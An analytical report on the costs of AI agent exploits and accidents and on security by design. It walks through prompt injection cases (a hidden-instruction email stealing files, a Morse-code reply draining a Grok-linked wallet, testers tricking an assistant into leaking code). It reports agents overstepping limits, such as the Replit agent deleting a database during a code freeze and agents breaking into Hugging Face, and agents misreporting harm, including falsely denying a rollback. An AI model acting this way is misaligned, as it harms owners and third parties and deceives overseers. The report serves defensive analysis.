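# The costs of preventable AI exploits and the case for security by design

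## What is a preventable AI exploit, and what is said to be at stake?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call and then acts on the results. People use agents to sort email, write and run code, process invoices and search the web. For this work, an agent needs text to read, passwords or access tokens, and permission to change things, so its owner can lose money, data or working systems if it has a flaw. An exploit uses such a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not authorise. US officials and many security researchers worry that exploits will hold back a useful technology. A common proposal is for developers to build security into agents from the start, as software engineers slowly learned to do with websites and operating systems. The case for this depends on how much harm the incidents cause and how many of them known engineering methods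 would have prevented.

### How an agent works, and where the flaw lies

An agent's model only produces text. Ordinary software, called a harness or scaffolding, gives the model its instructions and the documents for the task. When the model's output names a tool, the harness runs that tool and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task ends. OpenAI, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the systems around it.

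OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an AI agent might each handle a lapsing document-signing subscription while processing invoices. The employee recognises that renewing it is a new commitment and asks a manager. Conventional software stops because a renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help to get invoices processed, and so pay for it. Its credentials are valid and the amount is within its limit, but nobody authorised a new contract.

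Attackers can exploit the way language models take in text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short chunks of characters. The operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user.

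Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data apart so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation to enforce, and that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but in his view these methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with high privileges that an outsider can always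 manipulate into misusing them.

Opinions differ on how far better models could reduce the problem. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities accept that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, but conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past these defences. Much of their case rests on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target.

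### An email assistant with three capabilities

An AI assistant that summarises incoming mail, searches its owner's private files and sends messages can be exploited by a stranger who has not stolen a password. The stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant reads it, collects private documents and mails them to the stranger. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination that makes this possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The theft fails if any one of the three is removed.

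Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties, and an agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers any change the agent makes to a system as well as outgoing messages, so it also applies to attacks meant to delete files.

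Each possible restriction on the email assistant limits its usefulness differently. The designer could let it read mail only from known senders, which keeps most hostile text away from the model but leaves the owner to handle all other mail. An attack sent from a friend's hijacked account would still get through. Removing access to private files leaves little to steal but makes the assistant much less useful. Restricting what it can send probably sacrifices the least. If the assistant can write only to approved addresses, or if its owner must approve each draft, it can still read and summarise everything.

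Even that cut is hard to make, because an agent can send data out without sending an email. Willison points out that it can leak stolen information by loading an image or offering the user a link. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required human approval for many commands that could pass data to unknown domains, but it let the ping command run without approval. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an attacker could use the address lookup that ping triggers to steal secret keys. Meta concedes that people also approve things without reading them, and it does not offer its rule as protection against an agent's own mistakes.

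### Exploits, accidents and AI-enabled attacks

Those mistakes need their own category because cost figures for "AI incidents" often combine events with different causes. The theft from the email assistant is an exploit of an AI system. An accident is harm done by an agent that nobody attacked. In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI, whether or not the victim's system contains any.

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an article on a 2026 review by the security project OWASP, includes an example of each of the last two. The accident happened in 2025, when a coding assistant at the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. In the attack, in early 2026, an autonomous AI bot got in through ordinary misconfigurations in build systems, stole a publishing token and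 released two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach language models. Users downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in about three hours. Any losses further downstream are harder to classify, since the poisoned package ended up inside other people's agents.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds reported agent incidents offline, next to a matched control that lacks only the suspected cause. The system reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications. Most of the incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker, only an agent that missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. A filter that searches for injected instructions can't prevent such incidents, but a warning that named the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for all five models tested. Reported incidents are not a random sample,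 so the true share of accidents could be higher or lower.

Some controls help against both accidents and attacks. Help Net Security reports OWASP's view that an attacker using prompt injection would have exploited the same loose permissions that made the Replit accident possible. Tighter permissions would have limited both the accident and such an attack.

A few events are hard to categorize. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations with some safeguards switched off, got around their network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the definitions above this was an accident, because no outsider had attacked or directed the agents, but for Hugging Face it was plainly a break-in. Hugging Face bore part of the cost even though it had not chosen to run the agents. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone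 other than the party whose decision caused it.

### What "preventable" can mean

An AI exploit should count as preventable only if someone at the time knew of a control that would have worked, the operator could afford it, and it was reasonable to expect this operator to have it in place. A looser test would cover almost any incident in hindsight, since the owner could at least have left the agent switched off.

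Software security has an older literature on what it is reasonable to expect. Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, wrote for MITRE, the US non-profit behind the main public catalogue of software flaws, and proposed five criteria:

- many other developers had already made the same mistake;
- books and articles documented it;
- it was obvious to anyone who considered possible attacks;
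- the simplest standard attack worked;
- a tester could find it within five minutes.

By his definition, a flaw is unforgivable if it meets the first two criteria and at least two of the others. Whether a flaw qualifies depends on the date. Format string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as formatting commands, were rare in 2001 and well known by 2007, so a bug that was forgivable in 2001 was no longer forgivable in 2007. The same reasoning applies to agents. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, Willison's warning from June 2025 and Meta's rule from October 2025. Releasing an unsupervised email assistant with all three capabilities was a fairly new mistake in 2022, but it had been documented by 2026.

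The British approach instead classifies flaws by how easy they are to fix. NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities*, from January 2025, rates eleven kinds of mitigation from 1 to 3 on cost, public awareness, and technical feasibility. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. A flaw with an easy mitigation is unforgivable. In the NCSC's worked example, a database flaw was unforgivable because one of its three root causes had an easy fix, even though the other two had medium ones.

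This method would probably be lenient towards the makers of agents. The NCSC gives input validation (rejecting data that does not fit the expected form) a score of 3, the easiest. That fix is largely unavailable for prompt injection, because an attacker can rephrase hostile text in endless ways to get past a filter. The remaining measures score higher, with 5 for a sandbox (a closed-off environment in which a program runs), 6 for separation of privilege, and 7 for secure architecture and design. The NCSC drew up these scores for conventional software, so applying them to agents is questionable. If they were applied unchanged, many hijackings would count as forgivable even where a known control would have stopped them.

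"Unforgivable" is therefore too narrow a word for counting costs. A preventable incident is better defined as one that would have been stopped or made much smaller by a control that was known at the time and that the operator could afford. The definition includes "made much smaller" because many controls limit a loss without preventing it.

Whether a mitigation is affordable is hard to pin down because it depends on when the mitigation is added. The NCSC scores assume that developers build it in from the beginning, and the agency warns that cost and difficulty rise dramatically when they add it later. A vendor may have had a cheap option at the design stage that is no longer open to the firm that bought the finished agent. A sound principle also may not yet exist as a working control. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks and argues that established principles,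 "if realized", could have prevented them, but it also lists unsolved research problems that stand in the way of realising them.

### Security by design and three of its rules

Security by design means making security a requirement of a system's architecture and default settings, instead of adding it after release. For agents, the same researchers would start by treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Conventional code outside the model then checks what the agent may do.

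*Least privilege* means that a component gets only the access its task needs. An assistant that summarises mail needs permission to read it but not to delete it.

*Complete mediation* means that every request for a protected resource is checked. In the email example, checking only the send button would break this rule, because the assistant could still leak data by loading an image.

*Information flow control* means labelling data by source and sensitivity and blocking its movement to places where it isn't allowed. An AI assistant might be allowed both to read a tax return and to write to a stranger. Only a rule that follows the data can stop it from sending the contents of the tax return to the stranger.

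These rules apply the same check to the agent's bad request whether it comes from an injected instruction, an error or a badly trained goal, so security by design could apply to accidents as well as exploits.

### The claim and its three parts

The US government has also made a version of the claim that such measures are urgent. On 8 January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked companies and researchers for evidence on how to secure agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) states that, if left unchecked, the security risks of agents may harm public safety, "undermine consumer confidence, and curb adoption" of new AI products.

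The claim concerns the agents CAISI asked about, which are those that make lasting changes outside themselves. CAISI listed attacks through hostile data, deliberately planted backdoors, and harmful behaviour by models that nobody has compromised, so the claim covers accidents as well as exploits. CAISI did not want comments on the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Losses from AI-enabled crime, however large, are therefore not evidence for the claim.

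The notice is also cautious in its use of "may". A NIST press release four days later, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, went further and described security challenges as already hindering adoption. But CAISI itself asked how far security threats create barriers to wider use, which suggests that its staff did not consider the point settled. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the replies that May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. Neither the notice nor the press release gives a figure for the losses.

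The claim implies that losses are large, that they reduce the use of AI, and that better design would prevent them. Any of these could be true without the others, so each has to be tested separately.

The usual measure of whether a potential loss is "large" is expected loss, the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. For example, a hypothetical failure with a 1% chance of happening in a year and a cost of $2 million has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. An operator can compare that with the price of a control and with what the agent earns. Harm to public safety is harder to measure this way, and an operator that looks only at its own accounts will leave out externalities.

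Exploits affect the use of AI agents only if they change what customers and firms do. Customers may tell a pollster that they distrust agents but keep using them, and a firm may postpone a project for reasons unrelated to security.

CAISI says the least about prevention. The words "if left unchecked" imply that checks would work, and the NIST notice lists least privilege among the measures that organisations have begun to apply, but NIST also asks how mature such measures are. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the stronger claim that separating instructions from data, verifiable least privilege and information flow control would together eliminate a large fraction of attacks, once researchers have solved the open problems. David C, who expects less, thinks designers can reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, but that a language model may be the wrong tool where a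 system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

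## What have individual AI incidents cost?

Looking at what single incidents cost is one way to test whether the losses are large. This requires accounts from people close to the event, because news reports of agent failures often get the details wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* compared 253 reported incidents with the most detailed source for each, corrected 76 of the records and found two that their sources contradicted. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

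Even an accurate headline figure can differ greatly from the actual loss. It usually gives the value of what left the victim's control, without subtracting any part later returned or counting the hours of repair work.

### Money sent to strangers

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent named Lobstar Wilde an account on the social network X, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000 and access to trading software. Strangers created a token in the agent's name, put 5% of the supply (about 52 million tokens) into its wallet and directed trading fees there. Days later an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all 52 million tokens.

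Pash first suspected prompt injection, but his post *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (pashpashpash) traces the transfer to a software crash. A tool name longer than 200 characters had made the agent's old conversation impossible to load, so Pash started a new one. The agent reread its old messages and resumed its habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token for people who begged, but it did not learn that its wallet already held a gift of 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked the balance afterwards and mistook the whole balance for what it had just bought. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that observers suspected a decimal or interface error, but Pash is probably the better source because he could examine the agent's files. Under either explanation the transfer was an accident, since the man asked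 for $320 and exploited no flaw to get more.

The loss is harder to value. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's public incident monitor, puts it at $441,000. Pash puts it at about $450,000, and the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog values the same tokens at about $250,000. Figures like these multiply the number of tokens by a recent price. Hardly anyone could sell a twentieth of a days-old token's supply at that price, because selling that much would push the price down. According to Whale Alert, the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000.

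Pash had also paid nothing for the gifted tokens. The mistake made the agent famous, people traded the token, and the fees went to the agent's wallet, which held over $300,000 by the end of the day. Despite the "$441,000 loss", Pash ended up with about six times what he had put in. Someone who had given the same agent $441,000 of savings could not have relied on trading fees to make up the loss, and nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer.

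An attacker caused another large transfer in May 2026. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted to X, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of these wallets belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker gave this wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankr's full set of transfer tools, then sent Grok a crafted reply. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that the message was in Morse code. Grok issued a transfer instruction, Bankr treated it as coming from the wallet's owner, and three billion DRB tokens went to the attacker.

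Estimates of the tokens' value run from $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, says about 80% of the funds came back. AMBCrypto puts the figure at 80% to 88% but cautions that official statements have not fully verified the recovery. If the tokens were worth $174,000 at the time of the transfer, as BeInCrypto reports, and 80% came back, then about $35,000 was not recovered. The attacker might have kept everything if he had hidden his identity better. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, says he offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details.

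It isn't clear whose money it was. 0xDeployer says that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Bankr says it holds no keys to it. The published figures also leave out Bankr's repair work and any harm to other DRB holders when the attacker sold his tokens. The incident looks preventable, because an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok so that one language model could not pass an injected instruction to another. The developers lost that block when they rewrote the program, and have since added a stricter one.

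Newer models might not repeat either mistake. In offline reconstructions, five current models failed to repeat the transfers. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* then reproduced both with Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model. But the Grok theft also depended on Bankr accepting a chatbot's public reply as permission to move money.

### Runaway bills

An agent can lose its owner money just by overusing paid services. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. An accounting agent, which nobody had attacked, got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 costly API calls (requests to other software, which providers often charge for) in less than an hour. The cloud charges came to about $50,000, or roughly $3.30 a call.

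The article does not name the victim, so outsiders cannot check the bill or whether the cloud provider waived any of it. The loop also disrupted ongoing business transactions, and nobody has published an estimate of what that cost. If customers' payments failed or staff had to redo a day's accounts, the disruption might have cost more than the computing.

Wiggers reports two smaller bills in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. In the DN42 incident in May, an autonomous agent set up $6,531 of oversized cloud infrastructure within 24 hours. A three-person agency received a $14,000 bill from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for a single day because attackers had extracted its access keys and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models. The agency's case is ordinary credential theft, as nobody manipulated an AI system.

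Wiggers also reports a warning from practitioners that cloud billing lags an agent's spending by about a day, so an owner who relies on the bill will notice a problem late. The accounting agent's loop cost only $50,000 partly because it was short. At the same rate, 24 hours would have cost at least $1.2 million.

### Deleted databases

The Replit accident mentioned earlier has become a standard example of the damage a coding agent can do. Replit's agent writes and runs software for the company's customers. In July 2025 it was working for SaaStr, a business community for software founders, during a code freeze, when nobody may change the live system. But its task seemed to require a change to the database, and it had the credentials to make one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the live service's production database.

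According to Help Net Security, the agent then fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that a rollback to an earlier copy was impossible. Neither that article nor *Replication of Agentic Security Events* gives a dollar figure for the incident. Most of the cost was probably the working time needed to establish what was gone and to tell invented records from real ones. A user who believed the report about the rollback could have spent days rebuilding data that the earlier copy would have restored.

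Misleading reports from agents make other accidents more costly too. In the reconstructed incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. An owner who relies on the agent's summary may not learn about a deletion until a customer complains, and by then the last good backup may be gone.

The deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, is the best documented because the engineer responsible published an hour-by-hour account. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) says he was using Claude Code on 26 February 2026 to move a different website to AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a file listing those it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform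 had no record of the existing systems and began to build duplicates.

He stopped the process and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files across so the agent could compare the two sets of systems. The agent unpacked them, replaced the new list with the old one, which described the live course platform, and decided it would be cleaner to let Terraform destroy everything it had created. Fortune (2026) likewise traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

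The command destroyed the servers, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that without that copy, he would have permanently lost the data from older courses.

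The only cash cost Grigorev reports is an upgrade to his AWS support contract, which he bought during the night to get a faster answer and which added about 10% to his cloud costs. He does not estimate the cost of his own time, the day students had no platform, or the safeguards he built afterwards, which include a nightly job that restores a backup to a fresh database and checks that it works. He also stopped letting agents run any Terraform commands, giving up some of the convenience that had led him to use one. He had put both projects in one setup, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

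Most losses from AI incidents may have no dollar figure attached. The security vendor Cyera sorted 137 incidents of real-world damage by type in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The chart puts 69 under deletion and code destruction and 10 under financial harm, while the text gives 65 and 19. The mismatch makes the exact numbers doubtful, but deletions far outnumber financial losses in both. Some of what agents delete has no market price. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists one assistant that deleted a folder of a couple's photos and another that was told only to suggest deletions but lost track of the instruction and deleted more than 200 emails.

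### Stolen credentials and the LiteLLM package

The figures reported for the poisoned LiteLLM package of March 2026 are much larger, but they count systems that the attack could have reached. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers' advisory, describes the malicious code as a credential stealer that searched a machine for passwords, cloud keys and access tokens, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling one of LiteLLM's own. The advisory doesn't give the number of victims or estimate losses.

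LiteLLM is AI software, but no AI model in the victims' systems was at fault. The maintainers believe the break-in began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build process, and that attackers reused credentials stolen in a wider compromise of that tool. Help Net Security reports that an autonomous bot carried out the theft. Even if so, the people who installed the package suffered a common kind of supply-chain theft that could have hit any popular library.

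In a test by Mandiant, the flaw was in the AI system itself. According to Help Net Security, the testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and gave it an access token for an outside code repository that they controlled. The assistant copied sensitive internal code to the repository, which the network rules allowed because it was on GitHub, an approved site. The assistant had every permission it used, and the testers needed no stolen password. The company lost nothing because this was a test, so the case is evidence of risk rather than of actual losses.

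Reports differ on even the basic facts about LiteLLM's exposure. The figure of nearly 47,000 downloads covers a window of about three hours. According to LiteLLM's timeline, the package was available for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC on 24 March until the package index PyPI quarantined it, and the bad versions were deleted by 16:00. Trend Micro cites 3.4 million downloads in a day, but that figure includes harmless versions of the package. In August the security vendor Corgea (2026) relayed an estimate of roughly 434,000 automated build pipelines and more than 2,500 organisations.

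There could be more exposed pipelines than downloads because one download can go into a shared software image that hundreds of pipelines then run. But an automated system may download the same package many times a day, which inflates the download count. Some LiteLLM users, including those who used its official Docker image or its hosted service, were never at risk from the bad versions.

For a download to become a theft with a cost, the package has to run on a machine that holds working credentials, and someone has to misuse those credentials before the owner replaces them. A rough estimate of the loss would be

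*L = N × m × u × c*

where *N* is the number of downloads, *m* the share that reached a separate machine with working credentials, *u* the share of those machines whose credentials the attackers went on to misuse, and *c* the average cost of a misuse. Nobody has published *m* or *u* for this incident. Suppose that *m* is 10%, *u* is 1%, and each misuse cost $14,000, like the agency's AWS bill. The 47,000 downloads would then produce 47 thefts and a loss of about $660,000. If *m* were 50% and *u* 10%, the loss would be about $33 million. Both sets of shares are invented, and a fiftyfold difference between them is a good reason not to read a loss into a download count.

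Exposure costs users money even if nobody misuses their credentials, because they still have to clean up. The maintainers told everyone who had installed or run the bad versions to treat every credential on the affected machine as compromised and replace it. If 2,500 organisations each spent 40 hours on this at $100 an hour, the total would be $10 million. Those hours and wages are assumptions too, but they suggest clean-up could easily cost more than the thefts. LiteLLM also paused new releases until 30 March and brought in Mandiant to investigate.

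### Small sums and missing costs

The confirmed losses in dollars are mostly modest, and several of the costs have no price at all.

| Case | Attacker | Stated cost | Confirmed by | Recovered | Not priced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde transfer | No | About $441,000 in gifted tokens | Owner | Fees took the wallet above its original $50,000 | Effects on other token holders |
| Grok and Bankr transfer | Yes | $150,000–200,000 | Bankr's founder | About 80% | Repairs, effects on token holders |
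| Accounting agent | No | About $50,000 | Mandiant, victim unnamed | Unknown | Disrupted transactions |
| Agency's stolen AWS keys | Yes | $14,000 | Trade press only | Unknown | Clean-up |
| DN42 infrastructure | No | $6,531 | Trade press only | Unknown | Owner's time |
| Replit deletion | No | None published | Replit's chief executive | Unclear, though the agent's denial of a rollback was false | Working time, checking the data |
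| DataTalks.Club deletion | No | About 10% on cloud costs | Owner | All data, after 24 hours | Labour, a day offline, new safeguards |
| LiteLLM package | Yes | None published | Maintainers | Unknown | Misused credentials, clean-up |

The five cases with a dollar figure add up to about $686,000 if the Grok tokens are valued at $174,000. Nearly two-thirds of that total is the paper value of the tokens Lobstar Wilde gave away. The total falls to about $145,000 if we count only the $40,000 the recipient reportedly got for those tokens and the fifth of the Grok tokens still missing. That is little for an industry, but $14,000 in a day could be serious for a three-person agency. The table leaves out the break-in at Hugging Face and an OpenAI agent's access to Australian government health portals, where outsiders bore costs that nobody has fully added up.

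These sums are a poor guide to what the next incident will cost, because several would have been much larger with slightly worse luck. Grigorev's data survived because AWS had a copy he didn't know about, and most of the money stolen in the Grok incident was returned after strangers identified the thief.

These are also only the cases that somebody chose to publish. Pash's mistake brought his agent an audience and trading fees, and Grigorev writes a newsletter for engineers, who value frank accounts of failure. Even so, one reader sarcastically asked Grigorev whether he had also written a blog post after wiping a server by hand. A company with worried customers or a possible lawsuit has stronger reasons to keep quiet, which may be why the accounting agent's owner is anonymous.

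Some victims don't know that they have anything to disclose. A copied password still works for its owner, so its theft is easier to miss than the loss of a database. Trend Micro says people discovered the LiteLLM theft because a bug in the malware made it start endless processes and crash the machines it ran on. Without the bug, the attackers might still be collecting credentials. Public cases therefore probably understate thefts more than accidents, and the missing cases could include the most expensive ones.

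## How far can the survey figures be trusted?

Confidential surveys might reach victims who keep quiet, because a company may tell a researcher who promises anonymity about a loss it would never publish. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the best-known survey of this kind, puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than the year before. That is about seven times the combined cost of $686,000 for the five incidents with known costs, from Lobstar Wilde's transfer to the DN42 bill.

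But the two numbers describe different events. Hardly any of those incidents were data breaches, and IBM's most quoted AI finding is about attackers using AI, not AI systems failing.

### How IBM and Ponemon arrive at $4.99 million

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have had a breach. IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes the work. According to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed review of the latest edition, Ponemon held 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations in 16 countries and regions. The breaches took place between March 2025 and February 2026.

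IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines a breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records, such as medical files or bank details, at risk. An agent that gives its tokens to a stranger or runs up a cloud bill has exposed no records, so neither event would count. The report also excludes very small and very large breaches. Those in the 2025 edition ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records.

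Interviewees give each kind of cost by marking a position on a number line, rather than by taking figures from company accounts. The researchers then add up four kinds: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying people, dealing with the consequences (including fines), and lost business. Lost business includes customers who left and new ones who never came, so someone has to estimate it. Detection and lost business together made up 63% of the total in the 2026 edition, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

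IBM acknowledges that its sample is not scientific, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. The researchers did not test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs, and they believe their sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. They also recruit a new sample every year. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Kessem, 2025) gave an average of $4.44 million. The $550,000 increase since then may reflect a real rise in costs, or Ponemon may have talked to companies whose breaches cost more.

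### AI as the attacker's tool and AI as the target

IBM (2026) announced in July that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, and that these breaches cost $6 million on average. Most involved deepfakes (faked audio or video of a real person) or malware made with AI. An example would be a fraudster using a cloned voice on a call to persuade a clerk to pay them. The $6 million is therefore an average for attacks that used AI, and can't show how much flaws in AI agents cost.

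Of the 602 breached organisations, 21% (about 126) reported an incident involving their own AI models or applications. The two most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins connected to the AI, and cloud misconfigurations, at 27% each. Those percentages must refer to the 126, since 27% of 602 is about 163, which is more organisations than had any AI incident. Each cause therefore accounts for about 34 organisations.

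Emerging Europe lists the average costs that IBM gives for several groups of breaches, which differ in the part AI played:

| Group of breaches | Average cost | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All breaches in the study | $4.99 million | Any or none |
| Malicious attacks without AI | $5.03 million | None |
| Malicious attacks with AI | $6.04 million | The attacker's tool |
| Model inversion | $6.07 million | The target |
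| Prompt injection | $5.89 million | The target |
| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | $5.25 million | The target |
| Compromised apps, APIs or plug-ins | $4.37 million | The target |
| Breaches involving shadow AI | $5.39 million | A tool staff used without approval |

In a model inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. The average costs for this attack and for prompt injection both come from small groups of organisations. Prompt injection was less common than the two leading causes, so fewer than about 34 organisations can have reported it. In a group of 34, a single breach that cost $10 million more than the rest would raise the average by about $300,000. The $5.89 million is also the cost of the whole breach, and it is $900,000 more than the study's overall average of $4.99 million.

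Journalists can easily take the wrong number from a report that contains several similar ones. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), a trade magazine article, gave $6 million as the new average for all breaches and $4.99 million as the previous year's. Both are wrong, and the magazine's own earlier article, *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* (2025), had given $4.4 million for 2025. A reader of the 2026 article would conclude that the average had risen by $1 million in a year, roughly twice the actual rise. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026) gave the correct new average. IBM's own web page for the report makes the mistake easier, because the "6M" it displays in large type is the cost of a model inversion attack.

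IBM writes that AI-driven attacks added an average of $1 million per breach, but the attackers' use of AI may not have caused all of that difference. Some of it may reflect who the victims were. Critical infrastructure sectors, above all financial services and energy, suffered 62% of these attacks, and breaches of all kinds in financial services cost $6.29 million on average. In addition, 11% of the organisations that suffered a malicious attack could not tell whether the attacker had used AI. Those that could tell may have paid for a more thorough investigation, which would make their breaches more expensive.

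The comparison with 2025 has similar problems. Kessem reports that 13% of organisations in the 2025 edition had an attack on their AI, so the share rose by more than half in a year. Attacks on AI have probably become more common, but companies have also been adopting more AI, which gives attackers more targets, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

Of the organisations with an AI incident, 97% in 2025 and 92% in 2026 lacked proper access controls for AI. These figures alone don't show that access controls would have stopped the incidents, because only 40% of all breached organisations in 2026 used access controls on AI models and data, leaving about 60% without them. The gap between 92% and 60% suggests that the controls help, but people whose AI system has just been breached are likely to say that its controls were not "proper". Some of the other organisations may also have had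 no AI to protect.

### Sponsors with something to sell

IBM sells identity management, encryption and security automation. The press release announcing the $4.99 million average also said that companies using AI and automation for security had cut their breach costs by almost $2 million. Emerging Europe points out that the study did not control for how good a company's security was overall. A well-run security department may both buy such tools and contain breaches faster for other reasons.

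The release also reports that 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models can do in cyberattacks, "compared to just 64%" after suffering a breach. The 64% is a share of the full sample, while the 85% is based on about 356 organisations that answered a second survey in May and had already heard of such models. Organisations that follow news about AI threats may already have been more willing to spend. IBM's commercial interest doesn't make its data false, but it gives the company a reason to put some comparisons in the headline and leave their limits to the method section.

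Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reports that, among companies that turn over more than $1 billion a year, 64% have had AI failures that cost them over $1 million. The article takes the figure from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which works on a security standard for AI, and the briefing cites a survey by EY, the accounting and consulting firm. By the time the figure reached the article, it no longer came with a definition of "failure", a time period or any description of who answered.

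The meaning of the 64% figure depends on those details. A failure might be a stolen database or an agent's accident, but it might also be a fine, a biased hiring tool or an expensive project that never worked. An executive may count all of these, while a security manager may know only about the first two. The $1 million threshold also gives no average loss, since a company that lost $1.1 million counts the same as one that lost $100 million. For a company with a turnover of $1 billion, $1 million is 0.1% of annual sales. The survey may well show that AI failures are expensive for large companies, but it doesn't show how much of the money was lost to exploits.

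### What the official figures count

Police and government statistics don't come from companies with a product to sell, but they measure different things from the surveys. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) adds up complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025, the centre received 22,364 complaints with some reference to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses from all complaints.

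The FBI describes the $893 million in losses as AI used in cybercrime, and most of the money was lost to conventional fraud carried out with AI tools. Investment scams account for $632 million. Scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or to make fake videos of celebrities recommending a fund. Data breaches, malware, ransomware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps (thefts of a phone number), which the FBI groups together as cyber threats, account for only about $6.3 million of the AI-related losses, less than 1%. Even those crimes did not necessarily involve an attack on an AI system. It would therefore be a serious mistake to quote the $893 million as the cost of insecure AI.

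The same figure is probably too low as a count of AI-enabled crime. The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. Its loss figures can also be incomplete. Reported losses from the 3,611 ransomware complaints total $32 million, or about $9,000 each, but this normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help with repairs. Some victims report no amount. IBM's method includes lost business, so the two sources could give very different costs for the same attack.

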